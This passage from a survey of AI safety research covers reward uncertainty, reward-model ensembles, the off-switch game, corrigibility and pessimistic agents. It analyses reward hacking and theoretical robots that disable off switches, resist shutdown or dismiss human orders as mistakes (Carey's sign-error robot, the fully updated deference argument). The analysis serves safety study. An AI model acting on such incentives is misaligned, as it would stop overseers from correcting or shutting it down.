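- They subtracted, for each candidate, the logarithm of the sum of exp(reward) over all possible paths. This roughly corrects for how much reward that candidate makes available.

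Using the training features worked best, probably because the test maps usually had a path much like those in training. The researchers expect the right choice to depend on the situation. Caution about the reward therefore already relies on a default, either a state to stay in or a behaviour to return to.

### Five decision rules

Other rules can turn a posterior over rewards into a choice. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) describes the aim of risk-averse planning as low variance in reward, which suggests a penalty on the standard deviation. The shortcut's standard deviation is 40 × √(0.9 × 0.1) = 12. A second rule uses the mean of the worst 10% of cases. A third, minimax regret, picks the option with the smallest maximum regret, where regret is how far an option falls short of the best option under a given candidate reward. The corridor has a regret of 5 if the shortcut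 is harmless, and the shortcut has a regret of 35 if it is harmful.

| Decision rule | Corridor | Shortcut | Choice | Picks the corridor if the probability of the bad case exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | 5 | 6 | Shortcut | 12.5% |
| Expected value minus one standard deviation | 5 | 6 − 12 = −6 | Corridor | 1.28% |
| Mean of the worst 10% of cases | 5 | −30 | Corridor | 1.25% |
| Worst case | 5 | −30 | Corridor | 0% |
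| Largest regret (lower is better) | 5 | 35 | Corridor | 0% |

Four of the five rules give the same answer here, but each of them can go wrong. Subtracting the standard deviation penalises good surprises as well as bad ones. A route worth 5 with probability 0.9 and 45 with probability 0.1 can never do worse than the corridor. Its mean is 9 and its standard deviation is again 12, so subtracting one standard deviation gives −3 and the robot rejects it. The mean of the worst 10% avoids this mistake but requires accurate probabilities. The worst-case rule uses no probabilities, so a very unlikely candidate reward can determine the choice.

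A clear advantage of minimax regret over the worst-case rule is that it compares options under the same candidate reward, so it makes no difference where each reward's zero is set. It also counts what the robot gives up by being careful. If the shortcut were worth 50 in the good case, the corridor's regret would rise to 45 and the robot would take the shortcut.

A weakness of minimax regret is that adding an option the robot rejects can change which of the other options it chooses. Suppose the building also has a goods lift, worth 50 in the good case and −100 in the bad one. The largest regrets are now 45 for the corridor, 40 for the shortcut and 105 for the lift. The robot therefore takes the shortcut, whereas without the lift it would have taken the corridor.

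### Minimax regret as a training objective

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, apply minimax regret to a different uncertainty. They assume the intended reward is available during training and ask which situations the agent should practise in. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when a trained agent remains capable in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal. In their main example, a mouse looks for cheese in mazes where the cheese is almost always in the top left corner. A mouse that learns to go to the corner does nearly as well in training as one that learns to go to the cheese.

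Ordinary training maximises average reward over a fixed mixture of mazes. Suppose total reward lies between 0 and 1 and training stops once the policy is within ε of the best average. If the cheese is away from the corner in a share α of the training mazes, ignoring the cheese and going to the corner lowers average reward by at most α. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that whenever α ≤ ε, training can end with a policy that goes to the corner in every maze. Under minimax regret, an adversary chooses the mazes where the policy falls furthest short of the best possible reward. Against a corner-seeking policy, it would choose mazes with the cheese elsewhere. Any policy within ε of the minimax-regret optimum is within ε of optimal on every mixture of mazes from the available set.

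Their experiments used this cheese maze, a second in which the cheese was usually on a dish, and a third with keys and chests. They varied the share of revealing mazes from 0.001% to 10%. Agents given ordinary training pursued the wrong goal until the share reached about 10% in two of the environments and 1% in the other. In the first maze, agents trained with any of the regret-based methods generalised correctly at 1%. The strongest method combined an exact calculation of the best achievable reward with an adversary that also edits mazes, and it was robust in all three environments at every positive share tested.

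The best achievable reward can rarely be calculated exactly outside such small worlds. When the adversary estimated it from the highest score so far, the editing method did worse than ordinary training on the keys and chests. Most training levels had 3 keys and 10 chests, while the revealing levels had 10 keys and 3 chests. High scores were unlikely to occur by chance on the revealing levels, so the adversary underestimated the regret there and neglected them.

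The worst-case rule can fail in this setting when one maze has no path to the cheese. Every policy scores 0 in that maze, so all policies have the same worst case, and the agent has no incentive to go to the cheese in the other mazes. That maze doesn't affect regret, because no policy could have done better there.

These results do not apply to the delivery robot, because its proxy reward is wrong on the shortcut itself. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the reward signal is reliable in the situations where the goals diverge, and they note that real reward functions may be wrong there.

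### Ensembles of reward models

Engineers who train language models from human feedback face a similar uncertainty about the reward. For two outputs y₁ and y₂, the usual reward model r assumes that

P(people prefer y₂ to y₁) = σ(r(y₂) − r(y₁))

where σ is a function that rises smoothly from 0 to 1. Many reward models fit the same comparisons about equally well but disagree about outputs unlike those in the data. Training several and combining their scores gives a rough substitute for a posterior. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, argued that such ensembles are effective against reward hacking, using preference labels that they had generated synthetically.

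Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less favourable conclusion with human preference data. As in Lavaland, they first had to deal with a reward whose zero point is arbitrary. The formula depends only on differences in reward, so all of a model's scores for a given prompt can shift by any constant, which makes a minimum or median across models meaningless. The researchers therefore added a small penalty that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair towards 0.

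In one study, researchers trained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and then made five reward models from each. The reward models were almost equally accurate on familiar data. On summaries of Reddit posts, the largest scored 71.4% with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Yet when two reward models built from different language models each picked the best of 16 outputs, they disagreed more than half the time.

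Averaging the scores of five reward models led to better summaries than using one. When the largest reward models were used to choose among sampled summaries, a single model's choice beat the unaligned model's summary 85.3% of the time on average, as judged by a larger reward model. This rose to 87.3% with five models that shared their original training, and to 90% with five whose original training was separate. Using the minimum score, the closest equivalent to worst-case choice, generally did worse than other ways of combining the scores.

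The ensembles also failed in ways that no method of combining the scores could have prevented, because all the members of each ensemble rewarded the same unwanted changes. About 8% of answers in the helpfulness data were lists, but after reinforcement learning against the ensemble, about half of the model's answers were. Summaries doubled in length and copied more from the original. A model trained for factual accuracy wrote shorter summaries with fewer numbers, since a vague summary contains less that could be false.

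If each of five models independently overrated a given bad output with probability 0.1, all five would do so only once in 100,000 times. If they overrated it for a shared reason, such as a slight preference for length in the data, all five would do so 10% of the time and show no disagreement. Eisenstein and colleagues add that ensembles tend to represent uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad examples but underestimate it far from the training data. Optimisation moves a language model's outputs away from that data.

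Later researchers mostly reduced the computation that ensembles need. *UMM-RM* (2025) lists versions with one shared network and several output layers, versions with small trainable additions to a common model, and a method that averages the parameters of several reward models. However, the more of the network the members share, the more errors they may have in common.

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) gives a reward less weight when an ensemble of value estimates disagrees or when human ratings vary. The method cut reward-hacking incidents by up to 93.6% in tests that included grid worlds and simulated robots, with synthetic annotators instead of people. It assumes that the proxy's expected error is bounded by a function that rises with both kinds of disagreement. The unanimous errors in Eisenstein's ensembles violate this assumption, so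 the result gives little reason to expect similar gains with language models.

### Training a reward model to be pessimistic

Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, build the caution into a single reward model. They choose the reward function r that minimises

(value under r of the policy that exploits r) − (value under r of a reference policy) + β × (error on the human comparisons)

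Here β sets the weight of the comparisons. In each round, a language model writes 64 summaries of a text and the current reward model scores them. Training then lowers the score of the highest-scoring summary relative to the scores of the reference policy's outputs, while the last term keeps the reward model consistent with people's preferences. An output therefore keeps a high score only if the comparisons support it. Subtracting the reference value also fixes the zero point of the reward scale.

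Their main test compares reinforcement learning with and without a KL penalty, the usual way of keeping a trained model close to its starting point. The percentages show how often a judge, itself a language model, preferred the trained model's summary to a human one:

| Reward model | Wins with KL penalty | Wins without KL penalty | KL divergence without penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2% | 7.2% | 192.6 |
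| Pessimistic | 36.0% | 40.8% | 114.0 |

Without the KL penalty, training collapsed with the ordinary reward model, but the pessimistic one gave its best result, 40.8%. The trained model had moved a long way from its starting point without becoming worse, so distance alone was a poor sign of reward hacking. However, 40.8% is barely better than the 40.2% that the ordinary reward model achieved with the penalty, so the evidence from summarisation supports pessimism more as a replacement for the penalty than as an improvement on it. On film reviews, where the researchers knew the true reward, the pessimistic method scored 98.3 and the best alternative 95.0.

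The models had only a billion parameters. The accompanying theorem guarantees that the trained policy performs nearly as well as any policy of the same type that the data cover well, but it assumes that the set of possible reward models contains the true one. Pessimistic training also can't correct a preference that the comparisons support. If people had consistently chosen longer summaries for reasons unrelated to length, a reward model that fitted their choices could still favour length.

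### Pessimism when choosing among outputs

Caution can also come in after training. In best-of-N sampling, a language model produces N answers and a reward model selects one. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, show why a larger N can make the answer worse. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let ε be the typical (root-mean-square) error of the reward model on the language model's own answers. Coverage, C, measures how heavily a better policy relies on answers that the language model rarely gives. A high value means that good answers are hard to find. Up to a constant, the expected shortfall from that better policy is at most

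C × log(1/ε) / N + ε√N

More samples reduce the first term by making a good answer more likely, but increase the second by making it more likely that the sample includes an answer the reward model badly overrates. Even with the ideal N, the shortfall can be proportional to ε^(2/3), whereas the best any method can guarantee is proportional to ε√C. For ε = 0.001 and moderate coverage, these are roughly 0.01 and 0.001.

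Their alternative gives each answer y the probability

(language model's probability of y) × max(0, (score of y − λ) / β)

where λ makes the probabilities sum to 1 and β controls the caution. Suppose one answer in 1,000 is bad but scores 1, and all the others score 0.5. Best-of-1,000 returns a bad answer 63% of the time, whenever the sample contains one. With β = 0.2, λ is about 0.3 and the new method returns a bad answer about 0.35% of the time. Drawing more samples leaves this figure almost unchanged, because an answer's probability can only rise by a limited factor.

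The method would be just as unlikely to return a rare answer that deserved its high score, because it has no set of candidate rewards to compare and treats rarity under the language model as the sign that a score may be wrong. Huang and colleagues prove that, for any fixed β, the method's performance does not fall below a certain level, however large N becomes. The best β depends on the reward model's error and on coverage, which a developer may not know. On a set of school mathematics problems, the accuracy of best-of-N rose and then fell as N grew, but the pessimistic method's accuracy did not fall.

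### When the set of candidates is too small or too large

All these methods depend on which rewards the agent considers possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that inverse reward design will not work well unless the prior gives weight to something close to the intended reward. They mention a version of Lavaland that describes terrain by its red, green and blue colour values. Suppose the robot considers only rewards that are linear in these values, and its training shows that black and white floors are both safe. Grey is halfway between black and white, so every candidate reward gives it the average of their values. If lava happens to be grey, the robot drives into it. Because the candidates all agree, no decision rule in the table above would stop it.

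A larger set of candidates is more likely to include the intended reward, but it also makes the worst case worse. Suppose the delivery robot has a third option, staying where it is, worth 0. Suppose also that it assigns probability 0.001 to a new candidate under which the designer wants no robots moving about, so either route is worth −50. Under the worst-case rule, the robot now stays put. It does the same under minimax regret, because the largest regret is 10 for staying and 50 for each route. The robot therefore delivers nothing because of a candidate it considers very unlikely.

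The mean of the worst 10% avoids this outcome. It falls only from 5 to about 4.5 for the corridor and stays near −30 for the shortcut, so the robot still makes its deliveries by the safe route. But this rule relies on the prior to give extreme candidates the right weight, and the stated reward cannot correct that prior for anything absent from training. The robot would also avoid a pot of gold as readily as lava if the designer had mentioned neither. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect the posterior to be most useful for deciding what to ask the designer, who may be able to settle with one answer whether the robot needs to avoid something.

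## Deferring to a human who knows the objective better

The delivery robot expects to earn 6 from the shortcut and 5 from the corridor. If somebody nearby knows whether the shortcut is harmless, the robot can also ask. An agent that pursues a person's interests without knowing exactly what they are has a reason to accept that person's answer, even when the answer is an order to switch off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) presents a small model of this reasoning.

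### The off-switch game

A human can switch off a robot, and the robot can disable the switch. The robot is considering one action, which would give the human utility U. It can act at once and bypass the human, switch itself off (worth 0), or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the human either lets it go ahead or switches it off. The model has these premises:

- The robot's goal is to maximise the human's utility, whatever that turns out to be.
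- The human knows U. The robot has only a probability distribution over U, but that distribution is correct.
- The human is rational, and therefore permits the action exactly when U is at least 0.
- Waiting costs nothing, and the human's decision is the robot's only further source of information about U.

Acting at once has an expected value of E[U]. Waiting yields U when U is positive and 0 otherwise, so its expected value is E[max(U, 0)]. Whatever U is, max(U, 0) is at least as large as U and at least as large as 0. The same must hold on average:

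E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

The robot therefore never loses by waiting, and it strictly gains if it thinks U could be either positive or negative, even if it is almost sure that the action is good. This is a case of the general result that free information cannot lower the expected value of a decision.

The delivery robot's fallback is to take the corridor rather than switch off. A human who knows the true value would allow the shortcut in the good case, worth 10, and send the robot down the corridor in the bad case, worth 5. Asking therefore has an expected value of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 5 = 9.5, compared with 6 for acting at once. The robot gives up the shortcut only when it is harmful, while a worst-case planner would give it up on every trip.

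The robot gains from deferring only if the human's choice depends on U. If the robot models the human as pressing the switch at random, waiting is worth some fraction of E[U], which is never more than the better of acting immediately and switching itself off. Being switched off then carries no information about U, so a robot that expects its action to do good has a reason to prevent it.

### How the prior affects the incentive to ask

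Let p be the probability that the robot assigns to the bad case. Acting is worth 10 − 40p and asking is worth 10 − 5p, so asking gains 35p over acting. This applies up to p = 1/8, above which the robot would take the corridor if it couldn't ask. The last column of the table shows the results when the human sometimes gives the wrong answer, equally often in both cases.

| Robot's probability of the bad case | Act at once | Ask first | Most it would pay to ask | Human error rate at which free asking stops being worthwhile |
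|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6 | 9.5 | 3.5 | 44% |
| 0.01 | 9.6 | 9.95 | 0.35 | 6.6% |
| 0.001 | 9.96 | 9.995 | 0.035 | 0.7% |
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0% |

If the prior gives the bad case zero probability, acting and asking are both worth 10, so the robot will act without asking if asking has any drawback, such as a few seconds' delay. A designer who puts the probability at 0.1 would calculate an expected loss of 3.5 from not asking, but the robot's own calculation doesn't include that loss.

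Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a similar trade-off for a robot whose belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². Their human makes mistakes mostly when little is at stake. The robot's incentive to wait is

σ² × (average sensitivity of the human's choice to U) − |μ| × (probability that the human overrules the robot)

The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty and with how closely the human's permission tracks U. The second term is what the robot would expect to lose if the human overruled it at random. A robot that is certain about U defers only to a perfectly rational human. In one of their examples, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch, because the car knows quite well what it should do and the toddler's judgement is poor.

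Designers can't solve this by making the robot as uncertain as possible. In a version of the game where the robot receives a noisy signal of the human's preferences, it was most valuable when its uncertainty matched the correct posterior. Extra uncertainty strengthened its incentive to wait but made it less useful, especially when it had many actions to choose from.

### When the robot knows something the human does not

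The human may lack facts that the robot has. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, give the example of an assistant that has a piece of code for deleting files. Only the human knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the assistant knows which version the code suits. All four combinations are equally likely:

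| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits for permission, the human's best policy is to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, which gives an average of 1. If the assistant instead runs the older code without asking and asks only about the newer code, the average rises to 7/4, which no other pair of policies matches. The best assistant therefore sometimes acts without asking the human, even though both are rational and want the same thing.

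Garber and colleagues prove that an assistant can always defer without loss if the human observes everything relevant that the assistant does. When each observes something relevant that the other doesn't, the effect of more information on deference is unpredictable. Telling the human more can make the optimal assistant defer less, because the two may then do better by dividing the decisions differently.

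### Learning from orders

The off-switch game is one of a class of models called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning or, more recently, assistance games. A human and a robot act in the same environment and receive the same reward, but only the human knows the reward's parameters, θ. The robot starts with a prior over θ and keeps updating it as it watches the human, who can choose actions partly to inform the robot. In inverse reward design, the evidence is instead a reward that the designer has already stated.

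In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) studied an assistance game in which the human gives an order in each round and the robot decides whether to follow it. The robot estimates θ from all the orders so far and takes the action that is best under its estimate. They prove that the optimal robot, which uses the posterior mean of θ, does at least as well on average as one that always obeys, and that the two do equally well only if the human is perfectly rational. To do better than the human's orders, the robot must sometimes disobey, and in the long run it follows an order only when the order is optimal.

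These results assume that the robot has the right model. Milli and colleagues also ran simulations in which the true reward was a weighted sum of 10 features of each action, but the robot's model included too many or too few. Robots whose models had irrelevant extra features obeyed more often than robots with the correct model, and eventually performed just as well. When the model was missing features, robots obeyed less often than they should have, and could do worse than robots that always obeyed.

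For example, suppose three actions have the features (−1, −1), (0, 0) and (1, 1). Whatever weights the robot gives these features, the middle action never beats both of the others. A human might order the middle action because of something the features leave out, but the robot can only treat that order as a mistake.

The robot's estimation method also affects its obedience. A maximum-likelihood robot ignores its prior and picks the weights that make the orders most probable. It has two properties that the Bayesian robot lacks: it follows the first order whenever any other robot that estimates weights from orders would, and it behaves the same even if it is wrong about how error-prone the human is.

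Milli and colleagues use this to detect missing features. The robot obeys its first ten orders and checks, for each one, whether an estimate based on that order alone would have led it to obey. If it often would not have, its model is probably wrong, and it keeps obeying. This improved results when features were missing and did not worsen them when all features were present.

### An error that orders cannot correct

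Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, considers a mistake in the reward formula. A robot chooses between a safe option worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability and only the human knows which. In 10% of cases, a programmer has made a sign error, and the robot calculates 2 + 52θ. The risky option then appears to be worth 2 or 54, which is more than the safe one in either case. The robot can learn only about θ from the human's orders, so they cannot change its choice.

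In the 5% of cases where the sign is wrong and θ is 1, the outcome is −50, which contributes −2.5 to the average. No outcome is worth more than 2, so the average is negative whatever the human does. A shutdown button doesn't help if the robot decides whether to obey it.

If the designers instead hard-code the robot to shut down on command, the human can order the safe option and shut down any robot that disobeys, for an average of 0.9. But a faulty robot will avoid the states in which the button works if it can, because it knows that the human occasionally presses the button by mistake.

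Carey tries two ways of removing this incentive. The first is a large reward for shutting down, but this makes even a correctly programmed robot shut down, so the robot is useless. The second gives the robot, on shutdown, the reward it would have expected from then on if it had kept running. The robot then accepts shutdown if avoiding the button would slightly reduce its reward, but avoids the button if doing so would slightly increase its reward, for example by letting it reuse the button's parts.

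Carey also constructs a robot that would pass Milli's test, because its model predicts every order perfectly, and still fail. The robot treats a good action and a bad one as the same action and always performs the bad one. If the good action is shutting down, the robot ignores shutdown orders forever.

Carey chose these numbers to make the failure severe, and they don't show how often a real system would contain such an error. But the shutdown button exists for cases where other safeguards have failed, so it is a poor backup if it works only when the prior and the reward formula are correct.

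### Fully updated deference

Even if the programmers make no such mistake, the robot defers only because the human knows something it does not, so its reason to defer weakens as it learns from the human. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) attributes this objection to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Eliezer Yudkowsky's organisation, which raised it in response to the research programme of Stuart Russell's group at Berkeley, where the off-switch game originated.

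A robot that can learn by observation may have a better option than letting the human decide. It can disable its off switch, study the human until it expects to learn nothing more, and then act on its conclusions. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that other sources of information could give their robot a reason to do this.

In the corridor example, if the human answers wrongly 5% of the time, asking has an expected value of 9.1. If the robot could discover the truth by observation, it would expect 9.5, so it would give up as much as 0.4 to avoid leaving the decision to the human. Once it had learned everything, asking would gain it nothing. A robot that foresees this has a reason to resist shutdown even before it has learned anything, because shutdown would prevent it from using what it later learns.

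If the robot's final beliefs are correct, its refusal to defer does little harm, because it already does what the human wants. The trouble comes when a bad prior leads it to the wrong conclusion. Suppose the robot gives the bad case a probability of 0.001, believes that the human errs 5% of the time, and hears the human say no. Its new probability is

(0.001 × 0.95) / (0.001 × 0.95 + 0.999 × 0.05) ≈ 0.019

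This is below 1/8, so if the robot is free to disobey, it takes the shortcut. With a prior of 0.1, the same refusal would have raised the probability to 0.68, and the robot would have taken the corridor. A second refusal would persuade the more confident robot too, if it treated the two as independent mistakes. If it attributed both to one lasting bias, the second would make no difference. A comment on *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* describes an AI that is convinced someone loves vanilla ice cream and dismisses their request for chocolate as a reluctance to admit it.

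The main question in the dispute is therefore whether designers can write a prior that leads the agent to the intended values once it has seen enough evidence. If they can, the agent will hardly need correcting by then, but otherwise it will become certain of the wrong values. Uncertainty might still keep the agent correctable early on, giving designers time to find mistakes, as long as the agent isn't capable enough to anticipate what it will later conclude.

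In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) questions two earlier steps in the argument. An agent might not value learning, and one that does might not be certain that it will learn people's actual preferences. In either case, the inequality above no longer guarantees that the agent will wait.

### Broader priors and better models of people

Milli's simulations suggest giving the robot more possible goals than it needs. Most earlier assistance games had about ten or fewer, but *AssistanceZero* (2025) uses an environment with about 10^400. With so many goals, the robot needs more computation and more evidence before it becomes useful. Carey points out that nobody can do exact Bayesian reasoning over all possible worlds and values. Designers will need approximations, which can contain errors.

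Another way to keep giving the robot more to learn is to let the goal change. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) lets the human's preferences change between rounds, so a robot that allows for this has reason to keep paying attention. However, the model fixes the whole sequence of preferences before the first round, so it does not cover cases where the robot changes what the human wants.

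Better models of human error might help the robot interpret orders correctly. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that the standard models assume people act optimally or depart from the optimum randomly in simple ways, whereas real behaviour is far more complex. They work out how far behaviour can depart from each model before the robot infers the wrong reward. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves the original results again for a robot that uses practical machine-learning models to learn preferences from an imperfectly rational human. But a richer model of error also gives the robot more ways to dismiss an order it disagrees with as a mistake.

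Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, show how much depends on the robot's model of the human. In their example, the human and then the robot each add one block to a stack of two. There are two possible target shapes. One needs both new blocks at the side, and the other needs one at the side and one on top, added in either order.

Suppose the robot assumes that the human acts as if working alone. A rational human who wants the first shape always starts at the side, and one who wants the second does so half the time. A block at the side therefore doubles the odds of the first shape. If the robot initially gives that shape a probability of 30%, the block raises it to only 46%, so the robot puts its own block on top and completes the second shape. If the human starts on top, the robot adds a block at the side and again completes the second shape. Whenever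 the robot's prior for the second shape exceeds two thirds, a human who wants the first cannot get it.

The proposed remedy is a robot that expects the human to choose actions partly for the information they convey. A human who wanted the second shape would start on top, because this removes all doubt about the goal. A block at the side therefore signals the first shape, and a robot that reasons this way builds that shape as long as its prior for it is above zero. This is guaranteed only if the human is almost perfectly rational and has a distinct signal for each goal that they can send without loss. If someone who wants the second shape starts at the side without considering the robot, the robot will build the wrong one. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac argue that such a robot still gives people more control, because it responds more strongly to what they do.

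### Deference that does not depend on uncertainty

Carey would prefer a small shutdown module, simple enough for programmers to verify, that works even if the rest of the system contains serious mistakes. The robot must also have no incentive to remove or avoid the module, and Carey leaves open how to design such a robot. *The Shutdown Problem* proves that agents satisfying conditions that seem innocuous will often try to prevent or cause the pressing of a shutdown button, even when this requires a sacrifice, and that more patient agents will sacrifice more.

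*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) ranks several utilities in strict order, so that no gain in a lower one can compensate for a loss in a higher one. One of them rewards keeping the off switch accessible. An agent with such a ranking would wait for the human even where ordinary reward maximisation favours acting, as in the file-deletion example, where waiting lowers the reward from 7/4 to 1. The paper also proves that accepting correction and benefiting people are logically independent, meaning that neither guarantees the other. For example, a delivery robot might stop whenever told and still do more harm than good the rest of the time.

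Obedience also requires people who are available to give orders. *The Oversight Game* (2025) examines when to use scarce human oversight, without trying to learn the human's reward. With any of these approaches, designers no longer need a prior that contains everything people value, but they must still specify correctly what counts as an order, a shutdown or an accessible switch.

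## Worst-case planning over models of the world

So far the delivery robot has mostly been uncertain about its reward, but it can also be wrong about how the world responds to its actions. Reinforcement learning agents usually correct such errors by exploring, which means trying unfamiliar actions and learning from the results. This works where the agent can recover from every mistake. Much of the theory assumes that the environment is ergodic, meaning that the agent can get from any state to any other. That assumption fails for the delivery robot, which can't drive back up a stairwell if it falls down one.

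### Why trying everything is fatal

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) dropped this assumption in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*. They studied asymptotically optimal agents, meaning agents whose policy's value, in any computable environment, eventually approaches the best value attainable from their current situation. This guarantee is weak, because even a robot lying broken at the bottom of the stairs meets it if it can no longer do any better. They proved that an agent with even this guarantee will end up destroyed or incapacitated.

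Suppose the agent tries some course of action nine times and then gives it up. There is a computable environment that behaves exactly like the real one until the tenth try and pays the maximum reward forever afterwards. The agent's experience is the same in both, so in that other environment it would also stop at nine and miss the reward for good. An agent with a guarantee for every computable environment can't do this. It has to try every computable course of action infinitely often, in every recognisable kind of situation that keeps recurring. (The proof assumes that the real environment doesn't already pay close to the maximum forever.)

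If an agent keeps getting opportunities to destroy itself, each with at least some fixed probability of success, it will eventually do so with probability 1. At 1% per try, its chance of surviving 500 tries is about 0.7%. The only alternative is that the opportunities stop. Cohen and colleagues call an agent in this position incapacitated, because an advanced agent with no way to destroy itself would have lost many other abilities too.

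A Bayesian agent can avoid this outcome by ceasing to explore. In one example from Cohen and colleagues, a safe action always gives a reward of 1/2. A risky action gives 0 until some unknown date and 1 from then on, and the agent assigns probability 1/2 to the date never coming. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying the risky action at the start and switching to the safe one if it fails is worth 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for never trying. If the agent tries the risky action at step 100 and gets no reward, its probability that the date will ever come falls below 1%. Another attempt is then worth at most about 0.46, so the agent stops exploring. It isn't asymptotically optimal because it may miss a real improvement, but Cohen and colleagues consider its behaviour reasonable.

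They also propose an agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor, a human or trusted policy that can choose actions on its behalf. Mentee is more likely to hand over when it expects to learn more from watching, measured by the KL divergence between its later and present beliefs. Since its prior leaves only a finite amount to learn, the probability of handing over falls to 0, and in the limit Mentee does at least as well as its mentor. They tested it on a 10 × 10 grid with traps that gave a penalty of 30 on every step from then on. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Mentee handed over on about 7% of steps and outperformed both the mentor and three agents that explored for themselves, though those three had no mentor to help them avoid the traps.

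Mentee is safe only while exploring. When it acts on its own beliefs, it maximises expected reward, and if those beliefs generalise badly, its actions can lead to a disaster that the mentor would have avoided.

### The pessimistic agent

Cohen and Hutter deal with this by making the agent pessimistic when it acts for itself. Planning for the worst outcome imaginable would be useless, because something terrible is always possible. Their agent plans for the worst world-model that is still plausible, and a number β between 0 and 1 determines what counts as plausible. At each step the agent ranks its world-models by posterior weight and takes them from the top until their total weight exceeds β. Call this set M(β). The agent then follows the policy π that achieves

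max over π of [ min over ν in M(β) of V(π, ν) ]

where V(π, ν) is the value of π if ν is true. These world-models predict rewards as well as observations, so the agent's pessimism covers doubts about the reward too.

Suppose the delivery robot will receive the intended reward of the route it takes, and that it assigns the favourable model a posterior of 0.9. With β = 0.8, the set contains only the favourable model, so the robot takes the shortcut. With β = 0.95, the set must include both models. The shortcut's worst case is then −30, so the robot takes the corridor.

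A moderate β can make the robot less cautious than expected-value reasoning would. If the bad case had a probability of 0.15, a robot that maximised expected value would take the corridor, because the shortcut would be worth only 4 on average. A robot with β = 0.8 would still drop the bad model and take the shortcut. This kind of pessimism protects against a danger only if β is high enough to keep the dangerous model in the set, however severe the danger is.

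Since a pessimist has little reason to try anything new, this agent also has a mentor. It keeps a separate posterior over mentor-models, which are hypotheses about the mentor's policy. To decide whether to hand over the next action, it draws one mentor-model and one world-model at random from its posteriors and calculates X, the value of that mentor's policy in that world. It compares X with Y, the worst-case value of its own best policy, and hands over if

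X > Y + Z, or Y = 0

where Z is a random positive number that can be arbitrarily small. The agent thus defers more often when the mentor might do much better, and always defers when its own best plan could be worthless.

Cohen and Hutter scale rewards to lie between 0 and 1, which makes the corridor worth 0.875 and the shortcut 1 or 0. In this example, Z is uniform between 0 and 2, and only the current trip counts. If the robot with β = 0.95 believes that the driver always takes the shortcut, X exceeds Y by 0.125 whenever the robot draws the favourable model, so it hands over on about 5.6% of trips. If it knows that the driver takes the shortcut once in 1,000 trips, X barely exceeds Y even when it draws that model, so it hands over about once in 18,000 trips and learns hardly anything about the shortcut.

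With probability 1, the agent's policy is in the limit at least as valuable as the mentor's, and the probability that the agent hands over to the mentor approaches 0. This happens because each world-model either comes to predict the agent's observations correctly or loses its weight. If the mentor kept doing better than the agent, the agent would keep drawing models that reflected this, keep handing over, and learn what the mentor does right. The result doesn't bound how long this takes. Cohen and Hutter point out that no agent in a fully general environment can have a bound on its total losses, because one irreversible mistake may reduce its reward forever.

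### Respecting precedent

The main safety result concerns events that have never happened before. An event E can be anything that the history of actions, observations and rewards settles, such as "the robot has entered a stairwell". Let μ be the true environment and w(μ) its weight in the agent's prior. Then

P(the agent never causes E for the first time) ≥ 1 − (1 − β) / (c_E × w(μ))

The positive constant c_E depends on the event E. The bound covers the agent's whole lifetime, but not actions that the mentor chooses. If the mentor never causes E either, E probably never happens. Nobody has to tell the agent what E is or that it is bad.

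The proof relies on a world-model μ_E that is identical to the truth until E happens and gives zero reward forever afterwards. Until E happens, μ_E and the true model predict every observation and reward equally well. Bayes' rule therefore multiplies their weights by the same factor at each step, so the ratio between them stays at c_E, and no amount of experience without E can rule out μ_E.

If the posterior weight of μ_E is above 1 − β, all the other models together weigh less than β, so M(β) must include μ_E. Any policy that would immediately cause E therefore has a worst-case value of 0. The agent chooses another policy if one has a positive worst-case value. If none does, Y = 0 and the mentor chooses the action. The agent doesn't cause E in either case.

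It remains to show that the weight of μ_E probably stays above 1 − β. A run of improbable observations could push it lower by favouring false models over the true model μ. But when μ generates the observations, 1/w(μ | history) does not rise on average. If it had more than a 1/c chance of ever growing c-fold, a gambler could expect a profit by buying it at the start and selling after a c-fold rise, which is impossible for something that doesn't rise on average. So the chance that the weight of μ ever falls to 1/c of its prior value is at most 1/c. The weight of μ_E is always c_E times the weight of μ, so it drops to 1 − β only if the weight of μ falls by a factor of c_E × w(μ)/(1 − β). Substituting this factor for c gives the bound.

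### How much pessimism the bound requires

Suppose the shortest program for the true environment is 20 bits long, which gives it a prior weight of 2^−20, and describing the event takes another 10 bits, so c_E is 2^−10. A failure probability of 1% then requires 1 − β to be about 9 × 10^−12.

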